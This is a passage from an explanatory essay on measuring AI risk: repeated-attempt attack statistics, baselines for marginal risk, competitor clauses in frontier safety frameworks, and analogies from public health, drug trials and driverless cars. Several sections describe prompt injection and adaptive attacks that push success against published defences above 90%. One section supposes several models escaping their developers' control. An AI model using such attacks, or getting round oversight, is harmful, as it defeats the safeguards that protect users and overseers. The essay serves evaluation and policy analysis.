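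When success is rare, the relative reduction holds over many more attempts. As long as *k* × *p* is well below 1, the formula gives roughly *k* × *p*, so the ratio between the two systems hardly changes as *k* grows. A mitigation that cuts *p* from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 achieves a 90% reduction at one attempt and still 89.5% at a hundred. The reduction drops sharply only after thousands of attempts, falling to 37% at 10,000.

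### Counting the attempts an attacker needs

The same effect looks steadier if one asks how many attempts an attacker needs for a given chance of success. Setting the formula equal to one half and solving for *k* gives:

Attempts for an even chance = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a 50% chance of success, an attacker needs 1 attempt without the mitigation and 13.5 with it, which means 14 whole attempts. For a 95% chance, the number rises from 4.3 to 58.4, also a factor of 13.5. If attempts are plotted on a logarithmic scale, the mitigation shifts the whole curve to the right by a fixed distance.

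This factor has no upper limit, and it can be converted into the extra effort an attacker needs. If an attempt takes a minute, the mitigation delays the attacker by about a quarter of an hour, which will deter few people. If the company also suspends an account after ten failed attempts, each account has only a 40% chance of success, and the attacker has to keep opening new ones. Without the mitigation, the suspension rule would achieve almost nothing, because at least one of the ten attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time.

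The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal is more likely to succeed than it predicts, and one who keeps repeating a hopeless request is less likely to.

### When prompts differ in difficulty

In a real test set, some prompts get a harmful answer half the time and others almost never do. Suppose two chatbots both give harmful answers to 5% of single attempts. On the first, every prompt has a 5% chance of working. On the second, a tenth of the prompts have a 50% chance and the rest never work. After 100 attempts per prompt, attackers have succeeded with 99% of prompts on the first chatbot and 10% on the second.

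Mitigations can differ in the same way. Suppose every prompt has a 20% chance of getting a harmful response from a chatbot on each attempt. One mitigation halves that chance for every prompt, while another blocks half the prompts completely and leaves the others unchanged. With one attempt per prompt, both reduce harmful responses by 50%. With 100 attempts per prompt, the first barely reduces the number of prompts that get a harmful response at least once, while the second still cuts it by 50%. An evaluator who tries each prompt only once can't tell which kind of mitigation they are testing.

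Most test sets lie between these extremes, and researchers have found that they follow a power law. If *S* is the average success rate after *k* attempts per prompt, then −log *S* falls roughly in proportion to *k*^(−*b*), where *b* is a constant for each model. One team found this for maths problems, and Hughes and colleagues found it for jailbreaks. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) set out to explain it in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, because the formula for a single prompt predicts a faster, exponential decline. Each further attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt fails by 1 − *p*.

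Their explanation is that a few very hard prompts slow the rise in the average success rate. Suppose the prompts' chances of success on each attempt, *p*, are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The share of prompts that still haven't worked after *k* attempts is the average of (1 − *p*)^*k*, which equals 1 / (*k* + 1). So 10% of prompts remain after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. If every prompt had a 50% chance, only about 0.1% would remain after 10 attempts.

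Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law with exponent *b* appears only if the number of prompts with a success chance near *p* is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1) as *p* approaches zero. They checked this against jailbreak results for 159 harmful requests. Individual prompts followed the exponential formula on every model. The power law held on every model except Meta's Llama 3 8B, where every prompt eventually worked, so no group of very hard prompts slowed the average down.

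Hard prompts are also the ones evaluators know least about. After 100 failed attempts, a prompt that works one time in 10,000 looks the same as one that never works. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a distribution to the single-attempt success rates and projecting the results of many attempts from it. On simulated data, this estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of the usual method. But they generated those data to follow a power law, and a real model's success rates might not follow one.

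### System cards that count attempts

Some developers now publish how often attacks succeed after different numbers of attempts, mostly for prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, so that the agent follows them instead of its user's request. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 gives a single score against known attacks, and Google publishes no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

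An earlier Anthropic model shows what the extra columns add. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports these results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks:

| Attempts | Reported success | Prediction if every attempt had a 4.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The system looks fairly safe after one attempt but not after 100. But the formula would have predicted a much worse result at 100 than the test found, so the test probably included many cases in which these attacks had little or no chance. Readers could not have learned this from either of the lower figures.

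The published comparison for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, covers only up to 15 attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives attack success rates of 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% at fifteen, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The relative reduction is 60% at one attempt and 64% at fifteen. These are similar because both models are still on the nearly linear part of the curve, though rounding makes the 60% very approximate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had rates of 3.1% and 20.0%, so one attempt on it was more likely to succeed than fifteen on Opus 5.

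These results should not be combined with the Opus 4.5 figures into one curve, since the two tests may have used different attacks. The 15-attempt results don't show how Opus 5 would perform after 100 attempts.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 also reports results with and without added safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, a relative reduction of 27%. The two success rates match 11 out of 14 and 8 out of 14, so the difference may come from as few as three test scenarios. In a restricted coding environment, the model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards.

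### Stronger attackers

Counting attempts measures an attacker's persistence but not their skill. After 6,000 attempts at prompt injection failed in one test, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that this was no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. By the 3 / *n* rule of thumb, 6,000 independent failed attempts put the success rate below about 1 in 2,000, but only for attacks like those tested.

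Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested how much an attacker's skill matters. They took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. The defences' developers had typically used static attacks (fixed collections of prompts that worked on earlier models) or automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies the defence, tries an attack, sees how close it came and revises it. They automated this loop in several ways and also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Attack success rose above 90% for most of the 12 defences.

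Two of the defences try to keep an agent focused on its user's request. One marks the trusted text, and the other repeats the request after the untrusted material. Static attacks from a standard benchmark had success rates as low as 1%. An automated search raised the success rate above 95% for both defences, and the human participants also found hundreds of successful attacks. Even if the automated search had succeeded every time against an undefended agent, these defences would have reduced its success rate by less than 5%.

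Nasr and colleagues deliberately put no tight limit on the attackers' computing power. They tested whether a defence could be beaten and say they did not study how hard it was to beat. Their results therefore show only the high-effort end of the dose-response curve. A defence would count as broken even if it raised the computing time needed for an attack from a minute to a day. They defend this standard by pointing out that a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors is within many attackers' means. That is convincing where one success could do serious damage, but a company mainly worried about bored teenagers would still want to know whether its filter takes them a minute or a day to beat.

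Since then, developers have reported large improvements. Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios and found no successful injections, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the rule of thumb, the true rate for similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%. How well the result applies to other attackers depends on how hard the testers tried to adapt their attacks, which the number of scenarios doesn't show. Schneier, a security expert, still thinks prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but he accepts that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

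A change in the attacks can also look like a change in the model. In the February 2026 coding test, none of the 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 succeeded. VentureBeat reports that in May, single attempts on Opus 4.8 in coding succeeded 7.03% of the time without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The newer model may have been weaker, or Anthropic may equally have found better attacks.

### The strength of the mitigation

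Developers can also vary the other dose, the strength of the protection. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Companies can make these models faster by activating fewer experts. Refusals partly depend on the number of active experts, so that number acts like a safety measure, though it isn't one.

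The researchers sent 472 harmful requests to Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, which normally uses eight experts per token. They sent each request plainly and inside two published jailbreak templates, one that discourages refusals and one that dictates how the answer should begin. The table shows the attack success rate for each version and the model's score on a set of school maths problems.

| Active experts | Plain request | Template against refusals | Template for the opening | Maths score |
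|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.27% | 9.96% | 5.51% | 92.7% |
| 6 | 1.27% | 5.72% | 1.91% | 92.0% |
| 4 | 2.54% | 3.18% | 2.12% | 84.5% |
| 2 | 31.57% | 34.75% | 53.18% | 3.1% |

On plain requests, the benefit of using all eight experts depends on the reference level. Harmful answers fall by 96% compared with two experts, by 50% compared with four, and not at all compared with six. The 50% reduction comes from 6 harmful answers instead of 12, a difference that chance could easily produce. With the template against refusals, using eight experts instead of two cuts the rate of harmful answers by 71%, but using eight instead of four triples it. Someone who tested only two and eight experts would conclude that more experts make the model safer, and would miss the increase in harmful answers between four and eight.

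Much of the jump in the plain-request column between four experts and two is probably an error by the main judge rather than a real threshold. With two experts, the model can hardly do maths and often can't write properly. Of the 147 plain requests whose answers changed from safe to harmful, 67 produced mostly repetitive text. A second AI judge recorded a rise of only 1.48 points on plain requests, compared with 30.3 for the main judge, and a small fall with both templates.

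OLMoE had a smoother curve, which both judges confirmed. With the template against refusals, attack success rose from 24% with eight experts to 34% with six, 46% with five and 60% with four. The model's maths score fell from 71% to 62%, so it was still working reasonably well.

To mitigate this problem, SafeStart uses all the experts while the model reads the prompt and writes the first few tokens of its answer, when it makes most of its decisions to refuse, and fewer after that. Its dose is the number of tokens it protects. The next table shows the results for Qwen1.5-MoE with three of its usual four experts and the template against refusals. The original model's attack success rate was 46.6%.

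| Protected part of the answer | Change in attack success | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| No protection, even for the prompt | +18.4 points | 16.0% |
| First token | +0.4 points | 15.4% |
| First 8 tokens | −0.6 points | 14.7% |
| First 32 tokens | −1.5 points | 12.6% |

This curve levels off almost immediately. Protecting the prompt and one token removes nearly all the added harm, and protecting more tokens mainly reduces speed. The researchers chose eight tokens to leave a margin, and tests on 889 new requests supported that choice. Across three models, protecting eight tokens removed 90% of the increase in attack success, while protecting one removed 81%.

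The reduction also depends on the baseline. SafeStart with eight tokens cuts attack success by 29% compared with the faster, unprotected model (from 65.0% to 46.0%) and by about 1% compared with the original. The 29% figure is the relevant one for a company that already runs fewer experts. A company that still runs all of them would gain speed by switching to the faster model with SafeStart, but attack success would barely change.

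The effect on usefulness was mixed. The maths score was 58.7% for the original model, 56.3% with three experts and 57.9% with SafeStart. The original model wrongly refused 24.0% of safe prompts in a test of excessive caution. Cutting experts lowered this to 18.8%. SafeStart restored necessary refusals, but it also brought unnecessary ones back to 24.0%.

The right strength also depends on the attack. With the template that dictates the opening, protecting eight tokens on a model called Ling-lite was worse than protecting none. Attack success rose by 12.5 points when SafeStart protected eight tokens, compared with 6.8 points without SafeStart. Protecting 32 tokens reduced the rise to 1.5 points. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues did not test adaptive attackers, who would presumably look for requests that postpone the harmful part until the protection ends.

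### Reference levels in public health

The risk of heart disease rises steeply with the first few cigarettes a day, then more slowly. *Low cigarette consumption and risk of coronary heart disease and stroke* (Hackshaw, Morris and colleagues, 2018) combined the results of 141 cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time. Men who smoked 20 cigarettes a day had 2.04 times the heart disease risk of men who had never smoked. If the excess risk rose in proportion to the dose, men who smoked one cigarette a day would have 1.05 times the risk. They actually had 1.48 times the risk, which means that one cigarette a day carried 46% of the excess risk of 20. For women the share was 31%.

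A man who cuts down from 20 cigarettes a day to one reduces his dose by 95%. If his risk of heart disease falls to that of men who have only ever smoked one a day, his excess risk falls by 54% and his total risk by 27%. The percentages differ because excess risk is measured from the risk of a man who has never smoked, while total risk is measured from zero.

With alcohol, the argument is about who belongs in the zero-dose group. Many studies have found that light drinkers live longer than abstainers. But some abstainers gave up drinking because they were ill, and including them makes abstaining look dangerous. Suppose that over some period 10% of both light drinkers and people who never drank die, compared with 15% of former drinkers. If former drinkers make up 30% of the abstainers, 11.5% of abstainers die, and light drinking seems to cut deaths by 13% although it has no effect on them.

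In *Do "Moderate" Drinkers Have Reduced Mortality Risk?*, Stockwell, Zhao and colleagues (2016) pooled 87 studies and found that light drinkers' risk of death was 14% lower than abstainers'. After the researchers adjusted for who was in the abstainer group and for study quality, it was only 3% lower, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. An AI developer could overstate the benefit of light chatbot use in the same way by comparing light users with non-users, if the non-users include people who left after a bad experience.

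The Global Burden of Disease studies, which estimate how much death and illness each risk factor causes worldwide, compare exposure to each risk with a reference level called the "theoretical minimum risk exposure level". This is the exposure that would give a population the lowest risk, whether or not any population has reached it. The level is zero for smoking but above zero for blood pressure, because people need some blood pressure to live.

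The baseline level for alcohol has changed. The 2016 edition set it at zero drinks. An analysis for 2020 set it between zero and about 0.6 standard drinks a day for people under 40, and between about 0.1 and 1.9 for older people, depending on the region and its mix of diseases. A change like this alters the number of deaths attributed to alcohol even if people drink the same amount.

The strictest setting for a chatbot's filter is not necessarily the safest. A filter that blocks every answer prevents all harmful answers, but it also blocks the answer to someone who asks what to do about an overdose.

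## Reference levels for marginal risk

Estimates of how much danger a new AI model adds depend on a reference level, as do estimates of deaths from alcohol. Developers usually work with marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a stated reference situation. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that the total, or absolute, risk is harder to estimate because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances.

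Suppose 1,000 people with little training attempt the same dangerous project, and 25 of them succeed with the help of a new model. The table shows how many would have succeeded with other tools.

| Reference situation | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, only the ordinary internet | 10 | 15 |
| The best AI models of 2023 | 12 | 13 |
| The developer's previous model | 20 | 5 |
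| A competitor's current model | 24 | 1 |

The marginal risk ranges from 1 to 15 per 1,000, and each figure is correct for its baseline. An official who wants to know how much AI as a whole has changed the danger needs the figure of 15 per 1,000. The figure of 1 per 1,000 is for a developer who wants to know what withholding this one model would achieve, assuming everyone who wanted it would use the competitor's model instead.

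*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute rather than relative terms. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines baseline risk as the risk without language models, but notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline. The risk of losing control is zero without AI, so all of it is marginal.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

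*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) divides reference situations into two types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. In the table, the internet and the models of 2023 are pre-AI baselines, and the competitor's model is a post-AI baseline if nothing more dangerous is available. The developer's previous model doesn't qualify here because the competitor's model already helps more people succeed.

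A developer can measure every release against a fixed pre-AI baseline to see how total risk changes. But that comparison doesn't show what one more release would add when similar models are already available. A post-AI baseline does, but it doesn't show whether total risk has become too high. In the example, the new model adds only one success per 1,000 attempts to what the competitor's model already allows, but the total has risen from 10 per 1,000 before AI to 25.

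Pre-AI baselines get harder to estimate as time passes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses as its baseline a world in which attackers make no significant use of AI. For scenarios such as a ransomware attack on a small company, it estimates the chance that each step of the attack succeeds without AI, and then with it. Modest gains at each step multiply. If an attack has four steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds 6% of the time (0.5⁴). If AI raises each step to 60%, the attack succeeds 13% of the time (0.6⁴). Such estimates rely heavily on historical rates, and recent crime figures already include attackers who use AI. Analysts therefore have to use older data or ask experts to estimate what the rates would be today without AI.

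### A trial with an internet-only comparator

Another way to build a pre-AI baseline is to have some people work without AI. Researchers call the amount a tool improves people's performance "uplift". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that studies of uplift in weapons and cyberattacks typically compare a model's help with what people can find by searching the internet.

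In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that model reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

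The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed it, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) with only the internet. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with language models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

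The trial was too small for success rates this low. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group to finish. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Several other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The language-model group also succeeded about six days earlier and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis.

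The internet-only group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and public databases. Firewalls blocked all known language-model tools, including AI summaries in search results. Participants could read forums but not post on them, and couldn't email or message anyone. The comparison therefore estimates what all the leading models together add for a novice working alone with ordinary online resources. The models could add less for a novice who has a knowledgeable friend.

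The comparison can't show what any one company's model adds to the others, because participants could switch freely among the models. It also doesn't show how well safety measures work, because the models ran without their safety classifiers. The result is therefore closer to the risk before mitigation than to the residual risk.

We can conclude little about later models from this result. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended, so most of the work relied on older models. Those models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. A model that got these right would remove one obstacle, but we would need another trial to learn how many more people would then finish. People may also get better at using the models. In this trial, 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful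 resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their trial also left out some of the difficulties of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

Repeating the trial with newer models and the same internet-only comparator would show how the total uplift has changed, whereas comparing the newer models with those of mid-2025 would show only the increase since then.

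### Should a developer match a competitor's weaker safeguards?

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted 13 organisations with published safety frameworks. At least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. They belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Suppose a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker mitigations. Anyone who wants to do harm can use that model, so strict mitigations burden a developer, and perhaps lose it customers, without making the world much safer. Anthropic argued, in the version of its policy then in force, that the extra risk from lowering its own safeguards would then be small. OpenAI argued that a competitor's unprotected model would limit how much its own safeguards could reduce the risk. Williams and colleagues find this reasoning intuitively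 reasonable but question each premise.

A competitor's model is a suitable baseline only if it is as capable as the developer's own. Developers know other companies' models partly from published test results, which may be based on different methods or overstate what the models can do. Developers find it difficult to judge even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A developer that overrates a competitor's model could remove safeguards from the most dangerous model on the market.

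The competitor's mitigations also have to be weaker, which can be hard to verify. Companies keep some of their mitigations secret, and testing a model from outside may not reveal what its developer did before release. Two companies can get equal protection from different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own mitigations work, let alone anyone else's.

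These two objections are weaker when there is good evidence about the competitor's model. If a competitor publishes its model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone can download the model, test it and try to remove its safeguards. Companies have also evaluated each other's models by agreement. The argument for matching a competitor is strongest when the competitor's weights are public.

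A further premise, that harm doesn't grow with the number of people exposed to a poorly protected model, is clearly false for accidents such as bad medical advice. Suppose the competitor's chatbot gives dangerous advice in 100 of every million conversations and has 10 million conversations a month. The developer's chatbot does so in 20 of every million and has 90 million conversations a month. Together they give dangerous advice 2,800 times a month (1,000 + 1,800). If the developer lowers its safeguards to the competitor's level, the total rises to 10,000, even though its chatbot is no worse than one already on the market.

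For deliberate misuse, the premise is more plausible, because attackers can choose the weakest model. Suppose 100 people attempt an attack, and 20% succeed with the competitor's model but only 2% with the developer's. If everyone uses the competitor's model, 20 succeed whatever the developer does. But if 30 of them don't know about that model or find it too hard to switch, 14.6 succeed on average (70 × 20% + 30 × 2%). Lowering the developer's safeguards to the competitor's level raises this to 20, an increase of 37%. Williams and colleagues think switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a hosted chatbot to an open model may be difficult for some people.

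The last premise is that risks don't compound. Two models with different strengths may help an attacker more together than either does alone. If so, lowering the safeguards on the second model adds danger even if the first is already unprotected. The premise is even weaker for loss of control. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%. With ten such models, it's 9.6%. Williams and colleagues also suggest that several escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

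The argument is therefore weak for accidents and loss of control, and stronger for misuse when a freely available model is as capable and as poorly protected. Even then, a company has to decide whether to count models that competitors have not released yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that counting them could lead each company to behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

Companies might also face legal liability. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker who developed cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Avoiding any one mine would not have prevented his cancer, so the marginal harm from each is zero, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every mine liable.

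### Ten small increases

Suppose each new model is 5% riskier than the last, and each time the developer judges the increase too small to matter. After ten releases, the risk is 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times the starting level, and after fifteen it has more than doubled.

Testing may not detect the increase in risk from one version to the next. If a chatbot gives harmful answers to 8% of prompts and the next version does so for 8.4%, evaluators would need about 74,000 independent prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. After ten such increases, each 5% relative to the previous rate, the rate is 13%, and about 580 prompts per version would give the same chance of detecting the difference from the original. A developer that uses a test of this smaller size to compare each version with the previous one could therefore pass every release, while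 the same test against the original would probably reveal the increase.

Ziosi and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk rises across the industry without anyone detecting it. Baselines taken from existing models make this possible, and frontier safety frameworks use several different ones. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. It argues that open-weight releases in particular should not depend on comparisons with the same company's previous open release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has called the problem "risk creep".

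Standards can also fall suddenly. If every company measures itself against the least careful one, a single company that drops its safeguards gives all the others a reason to follow. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. They doubt that other industries would accept such reasoning, since an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulation instead uses existing systems to set a minimum. Under a principle known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the state of the art.

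### Biocreep in drug trials

Medical statisticians call a similar drift biocreep. It can occur when researchers test a new drug against an existing drug and only have to show that the new one is not much worse. If regulators approve the new drug, it can become the drug that the next one is tested against.

Suppose 20% of untreated patients die of a disease, and the original drug cuts this to 10%. Regulators accept a new drug if a trial shows that its death rate is less than 2 percentage points above that of the drug it is compared with. A drug with a death rate of 11% can pass if the trial is large enough. The next drug has a death rate of 12% and passes because it is compared with the 11% drug. After ten steps, the latest drug has a death rate of 20%, the same as no treatment, although every trial met the standard.

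One remedy is to keep comparing new drugs with the original or the best available drug, rather than the most recently approved one. In the example, the drug with a 12% death rate would then fail because it is 2 percentage points worse than the original. Another remedy is to base the margin on the original drug's effect rather than the latest drug's. Where withholding treatment is ethical, a three-arm trial with a placebo group would also reveal the drift.

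A developer can apply the same remedies by keeping a fixed baseline and limiting the total increase in risk. If the limit is 5% above the original model, the first release in the sequence above just meets it and the second, at 10.25%, exceeds it. The placebo group corresponds to a pre-AI baseline, such as the internet-only group in the laboratory trial. But a company that keeps to a fixed limit cannot stop its competitors from exceeding it, whereas drug regulators can refuse to approve a drug. Alaga and Chen therefore recommend that developers state which type of baseline they use, be more open about what contributes to risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

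### Current safety frameworks

Anthropic has changed its rules the most since October 2025. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. However, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act.

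Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced this approach in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect in July. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it plans to maintain or improve its current protections against helping people make known chemical and biological weapons. It does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

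Anthropic describes its earlier policy as a commitment to reduce its own models' absolute risk regardless of what other developers did. That description omits the exception in version 2.2, so the change from that policy is smaller than it sounds, but still large. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level of capability.

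The new policy has detailed rules for arguments from marginal risk. They apply when Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly because other developers' systems unavoidably pose risks too. In that case it must publish:

- what it knows about competitors' capabilities and mitigations
- how the comparison affected its risk assessment
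- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation

Normally, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from everyone else's models.

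Competitors can also raise Anthropic's standards. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed those measures. The policy gives competitors' behaviour a larger role than before but also requires Anthropic to disclose more about it.

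The capability thresholds use an older reference. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if a well-resourced team could use it to do what would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". Anthropic therefore uses a pre-AI baseline, in Alaga and Chen's sense, to decide whether a model is dangerous, and may use a post-AI baseline to decide whether to go ahead with it.

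Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it helps novices create known threats meaningfully more than unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would. For AI research, the baseline is how OpenAI's own researchers worked in 2024. These fixed dates prevent a threshold from rising every time a new model comes out.

The same framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim. The framework doesn't specify how much more protective they must be,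 so several companies with the same rule could all end up with safeguards only slightly better than the weakest company's.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework for its legal duties and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Anyone relying on the competitor clause would therefore need to check whether OpenAI has kept it.

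In version 3.0 of its framework, published in September 2025, Google DeepMind removed language that made adoption of its safety protocols potentially dependent on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. But the framework still allows lower security for a model whose capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. It also describes some mitigations as much less valuable to society unless the whole industry adopts them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered Google DeepMind's score for defining acceptable risk because the framework allows comparisons with competitors to justify deployment.

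The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats safety and security as separate commitments. Williams and colleagues conclude that the Code seems to let developers make comparisons with open models for security, which includes protecting a model from theft, but that it's unclear whether they may do so for safety. Treating the two differently makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download, but a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms more people as more people use it, whatever other models are available.

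## Human drivers as the benchmark for driverless cars

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Claims about their safety usually compare them with human drivers, who do the same job on the same streets and whose crashes the police have recorded for decades. The evidence includes real injuries and a known number of miles, which a developer can't get by sending test prompts to a chatbot. Even so, comparisons using only Waymo's San Francisco crashes range from 70% fewer crashes than human drivers to four times as many.

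### Crashes per mile

A crash rate is the number of vehicles involved in crashes divided by the miles driven, usually given per million miles. For driverless cars, researchers count the crashes that companies have had to report to NHTSA, the US road safety agency, since 2021. Companies don't have to report their mileage, and only Waymo publishes its own, so nearly every per-mile rate for driverless cars is Waymo's. For human drivers, researchers take crashes from police records and mileage from government traffic estimates.

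Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, examined Waymo's first 7.14 million miles without a human driver, up to October 2023. All seven authors work for Waymo. Human crash rates differ between cities, with 5.86 police-reported crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 4.31 in Phoenix. The researchers therefore used only the counties where Waymo operated, and weighted each county by Waymo's mileage there (in millions):

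Human rate = (5.34 × 4.31 + 1.76 × 5.86 + 0.05 × 3.39) / 7.15 ≈ 4.7 per million miles

The three terms are for Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The researchers also limited the human data to passenger vehicles on surface streets, because Waymo wasn't using freeways. The human data matched Waymo's driving less closely in time and weather. It came from 2022, and the researchers didn't exclude driving in heavy rain or thick fog, when Waymo's cars don't operate.

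Waymo's cars had 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, compared with 4.68 for human drivers, a reduction of 55%. They had 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.80, a reduction of 80%. The 0.6 rate is based on only four crashes. An earlier version of the paper gave a rate of 0.41 and a reduction of 85%, and one additional crash accounts for roughly all of the difference.

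### Which crashes count

Until a rule change in 2025, driverless car companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those. Comparing all of Waymo's reports with police records therefore counts scrapes for Waymo but not for human drivers.

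According to Kusano and colleagues, Cummings made this mistake in 2024 when she concluded that Waymo's crash rate was four times that of human drivers. The table shows how much the result for San Francisco depends on the human benchmark. Rates are per million miles and cover crashes with any damage or injury, except the police-reported rate in the first row.

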